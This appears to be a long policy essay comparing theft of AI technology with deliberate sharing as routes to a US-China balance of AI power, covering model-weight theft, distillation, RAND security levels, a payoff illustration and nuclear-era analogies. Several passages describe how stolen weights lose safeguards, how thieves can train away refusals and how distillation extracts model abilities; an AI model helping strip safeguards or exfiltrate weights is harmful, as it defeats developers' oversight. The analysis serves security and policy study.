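# Leaked or Shared: Two Routes to a Balance of AI Power Between Rival States

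## What do leakage, sharing and balance mean here?

The balance of AI power is how evenly rival states hold the ability to build and use advanced artificial intelligence. That ability is mostly held by the United States and China, and most writers on the subject put the United States ahead. The state in front, the leader, can lose its lead when the state behind it, the laggard, does better research or builds more data centers. It can also lose its lead when the laggard obtains the leader's technology, either because somebody takes it without permission or because the leader passes it on by choice and on agreed terms. Both routes narrow the gap in capability, which is the leveling effect, but many of the other consequences depend on the route.

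At the end of 2026, American policy restricts some transfers of AI technology to China and permits others. Washington uses export controls, laws that require permission before technology goes to foreign countries or foreign persons, to keep high-end chips from China. It also licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The two governments have also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). (Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks should let the two sides share best practices for testing advanced models and warn each other directly of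 serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

### What can pass from one state to another

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups what a leading state could share into three categories: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and a portion of the proceeds. Comparing sharing with theft requires finer categories, because a thief can steal some of these things and not others.

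Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Training know-how is the knowledge used to produce them: the architecture (the model's structure before training begins), the training procedures, and the experience of people who have trained models before. Weights give the receiver one finished model, while know-how helps it build the next. Know-how is also harder to guard in some respects. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, points out in its study of how to secure weights that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the laboratory, and that many more employees need to know it.

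People can use a model without possessing it. Under structured access, customers send requests to a service that the owner runs, and the weights stay on the owner's machines. The owner keeps its safeguards, meaning whatever limits harmful use, such as refusals, monitoring, access rules and the power to cut a user off. Dennis and colleagues note that, as of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered neither their chat products nor their programming interfaces in China, so China, the laggard in the main case, lacked even this kind of access. Structured access can still leak ability through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's skills.

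Chips are the physical input. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security proposal, compare them to enriched uranium because they are scarce, hard to make and possible to track. The three authors report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its score on standard benchmarks. This correlation helps explain why governments fight over hardware, but it does not show that chips alone make a good model, since the firms with the most chips also tend to have the best staff.

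Safety methods are techniques for testing models, making them refuse dangerous requests and keeping them under human control. Sharing them is appealing because a disaster in one country can harm the others. Finally, states can share money without sharing any technology. Dennis and colleagues list cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund. These would do little directly to raise the laggard's capability, but they could make losing the race less damaging.

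### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The weights of such a model take up a few terabytes, about as much as an ordinary portable drive holds. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying for training, collecting data or going through the failed experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced AI, treats having the weights as functionally the same as having trained the model.

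A thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and inference compute, the chips that run a trained model. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Inference is cheap for a single user, and in 2024 RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. But inference compute is the main expense for a state that wants millions of copies at work in its laboratories, ministries and armed forces.

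*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) presents an extreme thought experiment in which training stays at about the GPT-4 level while the computing power each model uses when running grows a hundredfold. A stolen model file would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4, which falls by a factor of about four each year, and the thief would still face running costs far above that. The file keeps more of its value if training runs also grow, and even if they don't, it is still a good deal for a thief with modest aims.

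Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend both on how capable a state's models are and on how many chips it has to run them. A leak evens out only the models' capability. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times China's total computing power. If so, and if both countries had the same weights and used the same share of their chips to run them, the United States could still run about ten copies for every Chinese one.

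### Between theft and gift

Tolerated leakage is theft or unauthorized copying of AI technology that the owner or its government could do more to stop but does not. Deliberate sharing is the intentional transfer of AI technology, access or benefits to another state on stated terms. The definitions exclude theft that nobody could have prevented, but such theft is hard to identify in practice. *Certified Safe*, drawing on RAND's work, warns that even large investments in security may fail against the most capable states. When such a state succeeds, an outsider can seldom tell how far negligence helped. In the exercises behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), where participants acted out an AI race, the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in every game. This is evidence that the players found theft plausible, but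 it is little evidence of how often theft succeeds in the world.

Several real cases fall between the two definitions. For example, a government may know that its companies' defenses are weak and leave them weak. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that American laboratories compare their security with that of startups when they should compare it with that of defense projects. A government might tolerate this because strict security slows research, or because it does not mind if the rival catches up, and the two motives look alike from outside. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that leakage may even weaken the incentive to race, because winning is worth less if the loser can soon steal the prize.

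Distillation mixes permission and theft in another way. OpenAI has claimed, without publishing its evidence, that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model by distilling one of OpenAI's, as Goldstein and Salib note in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). If the claim is right, OpenAI allowed the use of its model but not the copying. A company that publishes an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, acts deliberately but chooses no recipient and makes no agreement with another state. The licensed H200 sales are closer to sharing than their commercial character suggests, because a government decided on them and attached a condition. The motive may be revenue, but the definition of sharing requires only a decision and terms.

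### Balance or a lead

Those who want balance worry about what a state does when it expects to lose for good. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a laggard facing permanent domination would sabotage the leader's project, first covertly and in the extreme case by attacking its data centers. They also fear that officials in a close contest would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI to avoid falling behind. Goldstein and Salib add that merely expecting a rival to leap ahead could lead a state to start a preemptive war. They want both countries to get the most powerful systems at about the same time, for instance through a joint laboratory. Miles Brundage, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that rivalry already leads companies to skimp on safety and security, and that the results will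 get worse as models improve. Supporters of balance need not favor handing technology over. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the balance by mutual threat of sabotage, and they reject both unrestricted chip sales and the open release of advanced American weights.

Those who want the leader to stay ahead worry that a rival could win instead. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to decide military competition outright, so he thinks weak security amounts to giving it to the Chinese Communist Party. *Certified Safe* likewise calls the theft of a future model with military uses a disaster for the United States. A state that is comfortably ahead can also spend some months on testing without losing its lead, and it bargains from strength. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a very dominant United States might offer its competitors limited benefits to reassure them that their basic interests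 are safe. Goldstein and Salib concede part of the case. They imagine a footrace with a fortune for the winner and death for the loser. A runner who is half a mile from the finish while the other has ten miles to go may be right to run, but the two should call the race off if they are level. Much therefore depends on how large the gap is and whether the laggard would let it grow, which Hendrycks and colleagues think it would not.

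### Six tests

A stolen file, a chip license and a cash payment have little in common on the surface. Six questions allow a comparison.

1. Does the gap close? A transfer can even out the models and leave the leader ahead in chips, or close the gap only until the leader's next model. More leveling is not always safer, either. Dennis and colleagues point to theoretical models of competition in which a laggard that draws nearer sees a better chance of winning, and so enters a race that it would otherwise have stayed out of.

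2. Does each side know what the other holds? Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, locates the main danger in a long period in which states guess at each other's capabilities and guess wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whatever its real state. A theft can go unnoticed, and a thief has every reason to hide what it took. An agreement puts at least the agreed items on record, though it reveals nothing about what either party keeps back.

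3. Do safeguards travel with the technology? Most do not travel with weights. A model's trained refusals go along with the file, but the new holder can train them away, and the monitoring and the power to cut off a user stay behind with the owner. RAND considers misuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" entirely practicable. Structured access keeps the safeguards in place, at the price that the laggard must rely on a service that its rival controls.

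4. Does the technology reach third parties? Every holder of a file can copy it again. Hendrycks and colleagues, who otherwise expect great powers to deter each other, make an exception for terrorists and small pariah states, because they regard such actors as less predictable and think that attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and in strikes on infrastructure. How well the laggard guards what it receives is therefore the leader's business too.

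5. Does trust rise or fall? On the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues draw up, stealing weights stands on the same rung as covert attacks that degrade a rival's training runs, one step above ordinary espionage. Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that could make peace more attractive to a rival than an attack. Whether a rival would believe in such an offer is another matter, and a broken agreement may do more damage than a theft that everybody expected.

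6. Can anyone undo the transfer? RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the sources it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Know-how is just as permanent, since nobody can make an engineer forget. The owner of a service can close an account in a minute, and a donor can stop paying. Chips lie in between: a seller cannot easily fetch them back, but they age, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose firmware that would disable a chip once it crossed a forbidden border. What reassures the leader here can alarm the laggard. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state which had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable after their withdrawal than if it had never had them, and that powerful states could use the threat of withdrawal to coerce.

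## Would unpunished theft of models slow the race?

The Effective Altruism Forum post on weight security and racing argues that leaks make winning the race less valuable. They also make losing less frightening, because the loser expects to have the same technology before long. Stronger security reverses both effects and gives each state more reason to race. The post presents this as one plausible side effect and does not claim that stronger security does harm on balance.

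Peter Jordan, in a forum note called *Hot Take*, reaches the same conclusion by imagining two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain profit or military advantage by training one. Only a rich philanthropic group that wanted everybody to have artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the others, so all of them would have reason to hurry. The real world lies in between, and Jordan suspects that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive. He admits that he has ignored misuse and that anyone who mainly fears misuse has a much stronger case for security.

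The closest scholarly version of this argument is *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They doubt that racing will give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can contest it, partly because rivals can steal from the leader or attack it. They therefore cut the value of racing against a rival who does not race from 4 to 3 in their table of payoffs. The units are arbitrary, and they call the change modest. They use the likelihood of theft as a reason not to race, which is different from a reason to make theft easy.

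Each half of the argument has some support elsewhere. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. On the fear of losing, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who lagged in a simplified race game chose unsafe development more readily than people who did not. If theft kept laggards closer to the front, they might take fewer risks. But a simplified game is weak evidence of how a government that can steal models would behave.

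### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sole lead is worth 100 to a state, being level is worth 0, and falling behind is worth −100. A state can sprint, which wins the race but subtracts 60 from its payoff, or hold back and let its rival win. The loser then tries to steal the winner's model, and if it succeeds, which happens with probability p, the two states are level.

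A state that sprints can expect a payoff of 100(1−p) − 60. A state that holds back can expect −100(1−p), since it falls behind unless its theft succeeds. Sprinting is therefore better only if 200(1−p) is greater than 60. With no theft, its advantage is 140 points. The advantage falls to 40 at p = 0.5 and to zero at p = 0.7. Above that, the state does better to let its rival sprint and then copy the result.

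The threshold depends on what the state expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to hold back whenever it holds back itself, the alternative to sprinting is a level position worth 0. Sprinting is then worthwhile only if 100(1−p) exceeds 60, which means p must be below 0.4. Fear that the rival will sprint raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7, so a state that trusted its rival would stop sprinting at a much lower level of theft.

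Two other changes to the example badly weaken the argument. The example assumes that both sides steal equally well. If the rival instead steals from the leader with probability p and the leader steals from the rival with probability q, the leader keeps sprinting unless p + q exceeds 1.4. If the leader could never steal back, even certain theft of its own models would not stop it, because losing would still be a disaster. Astral Codex Ten describes the current traffic as two-way, with most advances in one country soon spreading to the other or being stolen by it. Chinese companies also publish many of their models. But a state about to win a decisive race would have strong reason to stop publishing and tighten its security.

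The example also assumes that theft wipes out the whole lead. But a winner whose model is stolen might keep part of the lead, because the thief needs time to put the model to work or because the winner is already training its next model. If the winner keeps more than 30 percent of its lead, sprinting is worthwhile at every value of p, even when theft is certain.

Whether theft slows anyone thus depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the race with the winner's advantage as an explicit variable, which theft would shrink. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that speed is in their selfish interest, just as people playing chess are not necessarily in a tournament.

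### Companies that build anyway

Jordan noticed a fact that conflicts with his own reasoning, but he did not explain it. If rivals can steal whatever the laboratories make, nobody should invest much in making it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion.

Part of the answer is that investors and governments want different things. Investors want revenue, and theft by a foreign state does little to reduce it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick list of motives, Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI by selling access to OpenAI's own model. If such a state tried, OpenAI could release a better model. Customers also pay for a working service, which a file of weights does not provide.

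Open-weight models are a harder test, because anyone can copy them without stealing. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts them about six months behind the best closed models. That gap has lasted for several years, and spending at the frontier has continued. In a July 2026 dispute over whether open weights would kill investment in the most advanced models, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued that critics cannot both call the frontier steep and valuable and expect free copies to end the spending needed to reach it. The objection is fair, but closed models have kept a six-month lead, so the record of open models does not show what investors would do if copies appeared on the day of release.

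States that steal models are unlikely to cut the developers' profits much. When Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety plans, argued online for better protection of weights, one commenter replied that leaks might do more good by cutting the companies' profits than harm by spreading the models. Another answered that a hacker skilled enough to rob OpenAI would be unlikely to publish the stolen model. This seems right. A state that steals a model for advantage wants to keep it to itself, which leaves the owner's market mostly intact. Such theft can discourage a government that cares about strategic position from building models, but so far companies build most of them.

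### After the first theft

The result in the illustration depends on p, the chance that a rival will steal the next model, and a theft can change p. Banerjee suspects that a victim would tighten its security so much that the thief might get only one good attempt, although he would not be surprised if it got many. Suppose that p was 0.9 before the theft and the victim's new defenses cut it to 0.2. Sprinting would go from 40 points worse than holding back to 100 points better, and the rival would also be much closer than before.

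A commenter on the forum LessWrong imagined a laboratory with weak security that builds, for commercial reasons, a model that makes AI research ten times faster. China steals it at once. The US government then secures the laboratory and races toward AI far smarter than people, to stay ahead of a China that now does research much faster. The commenter thought that if the security had come first, the United States would have had a larger lead, a better negotiating position and probably a longer delay before such systems. The commenter allowed that a laboratory without strong security might have to pause to install it, but doubted that this would happen in a hurried race, or at a useful moment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) draws a similar lesson from AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which the leak of one model's weights to a foreign power sets off a sprint to copy and scale it. These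 stories show only that the sequence is coherent, though the step from theft to tighter security is easy to believe.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner worries most about a theft just before what he calls an intelligence explosion, when he expects AI to do AI research itself and each generation to build the next at growing speed. A rival that stole the automated researcher then could start its own explosion, even from far behind, and both sides would skip precautions. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. He also rejects the idea that the United States would stay ahead after a leak by being faster in other ways, because he thinks China may be able to build more data centers.

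Aschenbrenner considers being level the most dangerous position, because a state that is level today knows it can be behind next month. In the illustration, by contrast, being level is worth 0 and the position is calm. If Aschenbrenner is right about how fast AI will improve, theft moves the race into its most dangerous stage. If progress is slower, two states with the same model have more time to notice that neither is about to win.

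### Two LessWrong commenters disagree

The fullest exchange on this question took place under a short LessWrong post by tlevin. Tlevin proposed that policy against AI catastrophe comes down to two requirements for models that could greatly speed up research. The public should know that such models exist, and nobody should be able to steal them, because theft would put several actors under heavy pressure to rush.

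A commenter called habryka doubted the second requirement. Habryka's main concern was that a state will race harder if it suspects its rival has a decisive model and cannot check by stealing it. Suppose two states are level, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. Each invests more to be safe, sees the other investing, and invests more again. Habryka guessed that the best stable arrangement would let the major nations get at each other's models, and saw the weaker protection of profits as a further, smaller benefit. Habryka admitted not knowing whether hardening models against theft makes racing better or worse overall.

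The formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports the worry about secrecy. In it, firms agree to slow down, but each can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. A thief who can look inside a laboratory shortens the delay, but so does a spy who copies nothing. The commenter who told the story of the tenfold speed-up thought ordinary spying might supply enough verification by default.

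Tlevin answered with a scenario. Country X has a model that automates 90 percent of AI research, and enough chips to reach superintelligence in two steps of about four months each. Country Y gets the model's weights but has a fifth of the chips, so each step takes it 20 months. Neither knows these figures exactly, so X fears that Y could reach superintelligence in as little as five months, and Y fears much the same of X. Without the weights, Y would have needed at least a year to build a similar model, so X could have counted on 17 months instead of five. X could have spent more than half its chips on safety work and used the extra time to negotiate.

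But in tlevin's central estimates, the thief needs 40 months and the leader needs eight. The danger comes from the pessimistic end of the estimates, because X races when it cannot rule out a fast rival. Habryka was describing the same kind of fear, but tlevin and habryka disagree about whether theft reduces or increases it.

They also disagreed about whether nuclear weapons are a good comparison. Habryka argued that knowing how many warheads the other side has slows an arms race. Tlevin replied that inspecting warheads does not give the inspector any, while stealing a model gives the thief a copy. Having warheads also does little to help a state make more, whereas a model can help build its successor. And extra warheads add almost nothing once a state has several thousand, but a state that stops after building a powerful model may give a huge advantage to a rival that continues. Habryka accepted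 that it would be "very scary" to have more of the world's computing power working on AI research with the best available model, but thought chips would probably matter more than weights, which would keep the nuclear comparison closer.

Others in the thread worried about misuse. One argued that a weak state or a rich group could get the knowledge for a biological weapon from only brief use of a strong model. Habryka answered that such harms were vastly smaller than the risk of AI itself killing everyone. This is an odd basis for tolerating theft, since readers who rank those dangers the other way, or who think both are serious, have little reason to accept habryka's doubts about security.

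Theft must also be preventable for the question to matter. Habryka thought that protecting weights from a determined state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, agrees that it is very hard but still thinks model weights are worth trying to protect.

### What the thief gets and what the victim learns

Theft scores poorly on the six tests, even on leveling. Banerjee expects weights alone to yield few insights into how to build the next model, though he adds that whoever can steal weights has probably taken research secrets too. An unreleased model is more valuable to steal if it speeds up research. In Banerjee's example, a model that makes AI research five times faster would help a lagging country leap ahead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, warns that theft could erase years of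 technological advantage and also worsen the race. But the victim keeps its chips, its staff and the projects already under way.

Theft would weaken safeguards most. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would carry risks like those of openly published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, and the thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely. Stein-Perlman argues for security on these grounds. He says that if a laboratory cannot keep its most dangerous models from careless actors, most of its safety work is wasted, because the work depends on how the laboratory itself runs the model. Only properties that a thief is unlikely to reverse would still help, such as really having good aims or lacking dangerous knowledge that the developers removed. He thinks making a model safe to lose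 is much harder than making one safe to deploy. His AI Lab Watch newsletter nonetheless judged that companies were not on track to stop state-level theft by 2027.

One reply called his view overstated, since careful actors who hold most of the world's chips might keep most of the power even if rogue copies are circulating. This is plausible for a contest between states, but less reassuring about a small group that needs only a few chips to do harm.

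Such a group might never see the stolen model. A state that publishes stolen weights, or sells access to them, risks trouble with the country it robbed. Banerjee notes that the developer could recognize its own model, for instance by training in a hidden response to a secret phrase. Selling to another government is more discreet, and he thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, though he doubts that weights are worth much if free models are only months behind. Aschenbrenner worries that defenses too weak to stop China may also be too weak to stop Russia, Iran or North Korea. A government that tolerates theft in the hope of calming one rival cannot control who else steals the models.

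The dampening argument depends heavily on what the victim expects. In the illustration, p works through expectation, so a government holds back only if it believes, before it sprints, that its rival will steal the result. A government that wrongly thinks its secrets are safe will sprint anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, which could mean that none had occurred or that victims had not noticed or had kept quiet. The public record is therefore a weak basis for expecting theft of the next model.

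The thief knows more about its rival than the victim does, but only as of the day of the theft, and it can only guess at what the leader has trained since. The victim has to estimate what the thief has, and may not know that it needs to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about how it changes the balance of power.

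Trust is unlikely in these conditions. A state that discovers one theft has to ask what else the thief took and how long it had access, and the thief cannot answer credibly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes mistrust that blocks credible verification while each side keeps hacking the other. Leaving the theft unpunished does not restore trust. The thief will probably think it got away with the theft through its own skill or the victim's carelessness, and neither gives it a reason to show restraint in return.

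## Can weak lab security be a deliberate, deniable way to share?

A government that wanted its rival to catch up could deliberately leave a laboratory badly protected and call the result a theft. The thief might then wrongly credit its own skill or the victim's carelessness. It is hard to find out whether any government does this, because three different attitudes look the same from outside.

A neglectful owner protects its technology badly but would prefer to keep it from rivals. An acquiescent owner knows that a rival is taking the technology and dislikes this, but decides that stopping it would be too burdensome. An owner with intent wants the rival to have the technology. If stopping the theft were no burden at all, the neglectful and acquiescent owners would stop it, and only the owner with intent would let it continue. An outsider needs evidence of what the owner knew to tell neglect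 from acquiescence. Recognizing intent requires evidence of what the owner wanted, which is much harder to get.

### What deniability buys and costs

A leading state that shares AI technology by deliberately keeping its lab security weak needs no treaty or vote. It makes no public concession for domestic opponents to attack, and it can keep denouncing the theft it allows. Allies who want the same technology cannot cite the sharing as a precedent.

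In exchange, the leader gives up the chance to set terms, such as asking the rival to keep the model away from its armed forces, guard the file, or offer something in return. Most of the safeguards are also lost, as with any stolen model.

The leader is also unlikely to earn any credit, because the rival cannot tell whether the weak security is deliberate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rival sees a 5 percent chance that the leader secretly wants to share. A leader that did would certainly leave its laboratories open, while other leaders would do so 60 percent of the time through carelessness. Finding an open laboratory should then raise the rival's estimate only to about 8 percent. If other leaders were careless only 2 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to about 72 percent. But in a country where good security was normal, one open laboratory would make the leader's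 own legislators suspicious too. Weak security is therefore deniable only where it is common, and there the rival has little reason to read it as goodwill. It also takes little effort, which makes it a poor signal in any case.

A cautious thief might even suspect a trap. RAND's advice to well-defended laboratories includes planting decoys for intruders to find.

The leader could remove the doubt by privately telling the rival what it was doing. But it would then have a secret agreement, which the rival could expose at any time.

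### RAND's five levels and where the laboratories stand

Most people in the field judge a lab's security using a scale from a 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts. The scale sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | What the defenses should usually stop | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
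| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

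SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much a state wants the model. The top agencies can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the few operations they care about most. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected laboratories to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

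The latest rating comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (December 2026), which relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale. If that scale is RAND's or similar, the companies can resist many criminals but cannot count on resisting a foreign intelligence service.

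Recent incidents fit this rating. Outsiders got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in under 12 hours, and friendly hackers needed 72 hours to reach the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees, according to a Vox report that Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟* summarizes in Arabic. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. In Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer notes that the charge concerns illegal recording, with no mention of trade secrets or foreign agents. OpenAI has said it sees no sign that the engineer improperly obtained weights, source code or customer data. These incidents show that outsiders and insiders can get close to research secrets, though that falls short of stealing a model.

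OpenAI says that it invests heavily in defenses against insiders, criminals and states. It moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. It has also reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Company plans have fallen short of the threat. AI Lab Watch, reviewing policies that predate Anthropic's rewrite of its own in February 2026, found that they aimed at only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. Anthropic's standard at the time expressly excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. AI Lab Watch adds that a company cannot prove its level of security to others even if it wants to, so competitors will suspect each other of cutting corners. A rival government has the same difficulty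 when it tries to infer the motive behind a weak defense.

### Why security is weak without a plan behind it

Strong security slows research. Brundage points out that a company only months ahead of its competitors cannot accept a measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor. American laboratories also cannot require security clearances for everybody, because they depend on many non-citizens. And a theft that the public never hears about may not hurt the company, even if it greatly harms the country.

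Employees at OpenAI describe the same pressure. The Indian Express reports that staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and that some concluded managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." These accounts come from people with a grievance, but they match what outsiders would expect from the competition.

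Some protections are also slow to build. AI Lab Watch reports an impression among security specialists that reaching SL5 takes at least a couple of years unless a company spends prohibitive sums, so a company cannot wait until it needs SL5 to start working toward it. The first revision of a detailed standard for data centers at that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates only from 2026. Research ideas are even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 ways to steal them. To protect them from the strongest states, a laboratory might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. According to the paper, some of these measures might require government support and years of preparation.

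The attackers are also very good. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, which nobody considers deliberate. Sophisticated intruders usually go undetected in a network for years. Since cost, haste and skilled attackers already explain weak security, the weakness alone is almost no evidence of intent.

### Secret help for France

Governments have quietly shared dangerous technology or tolerated its spread before. American help to the French nuclear program is the case closest to deliberate sharing. In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon for help with ballistic missiles, according to *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011), a collection of declassified documents. President Richard Nixon decided to cooperate after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. In 1971 he approved limited aid to make France's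 existing missiles more reliable, but not to help it develop new ones.

In 1973 the French asked for more help, including "negative guidance" on warheads. The French would describe their work, and American officials would tell them when they were on the wrong track, without handing over a design. The Atomic Energy Act restricted the transfer of weapon designs, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed such hints did not need the consent of Congress.

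The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* suggests why the White House wanted secrecy. Other allies might have asked for the same help, and sharing design information would have cast doubt on American good faith in ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kissinger gave out information in "tid-bits" to keep his influence over France, and he hoped to use that influence against European unity. When relations worsened after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, talks on the newest French requests stalled, although earlier missile help continued.

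It is unclear when negative guidance began. In 1975 a White House aide told the French that the law stood in the way. Richard Ullman, the Princeton political scientist who revealed the program in 1989, relied on interviews that go further than the released documents. His sources admitted that nobody knew what American scientists told French colleagues over lunch once they had permission to talk. The French may therefore have learned more than the program's managers decided to share, even though the program was secret and tightly run.

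The French case is a poor model for sharing through weak security. Secrecy hid the program from the public and much of the US government, but not from France, which had asked for the help and accepted limits on it. Kissinger could slow the help when French policy displeased him. France was also an ally against the Soviet Union. Nor did the program stay deniable. After Ullman's article, the George H. W. Bush administration confirmed that the United States had shared nuclear information but denied that this broke the law, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*.

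### Looking away from Pakistan

Pakistan in the 1980s is a clearer case of acquiescence. The United States was sending aid through Pakistan to the rebels fighting Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in July 1982 the Reagan administration sent General Vernon Walters to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, with intelligence about secret purchases of nuclear technology. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, show that in December Reagan told Zia not to assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or reprocess nuclear fuel outside those safeguards.

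Washington was reluctant to enforce these limits. A 1985 law made aid depend on the president certifying that Pakistan was not producing nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), Reagan and then Bush issued this certification until October 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. In 1987, US authorities arrested a Pakistani on charges of illegal nuclear procurement. The head of the US arms control agency then wanted to cut aid, but the administration was split (National Security Archive, 2013).

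The journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark go further, contending that the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon allowed the program to stay on track (Mother Jones, 2007). The declassified record fits a weaker reading. Officials knew that Pakistan was moving toward weapons, but they feared the result and repeatedly warned Zia, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. They would probably have stopped the program if doing so had not endangered the war in Afghanistan. The analogy with AI is limited because Washington was tolerating a partner's program, whereas a state leading in AI would be tolerating theft from its own companies.

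### Has any AI power meant its technology to leak?

None of these security reviews, official statements or press investigations contains evidence that an AI power intended its technology to leak to a rival.

The American government has mostly acted as if it wanted the copying to stop. Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models and promised to help companies resist. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and recommended countermeasures. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected such accusations and threatened countermeasures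 if Washington used the accusations to contain Chinese AI. Public denunciation is weak evidence by itself, since a French defense minister also denied discussing nuclear cooperation in 1972. But a government that wanted the leak would have little reason to help companies stop it.

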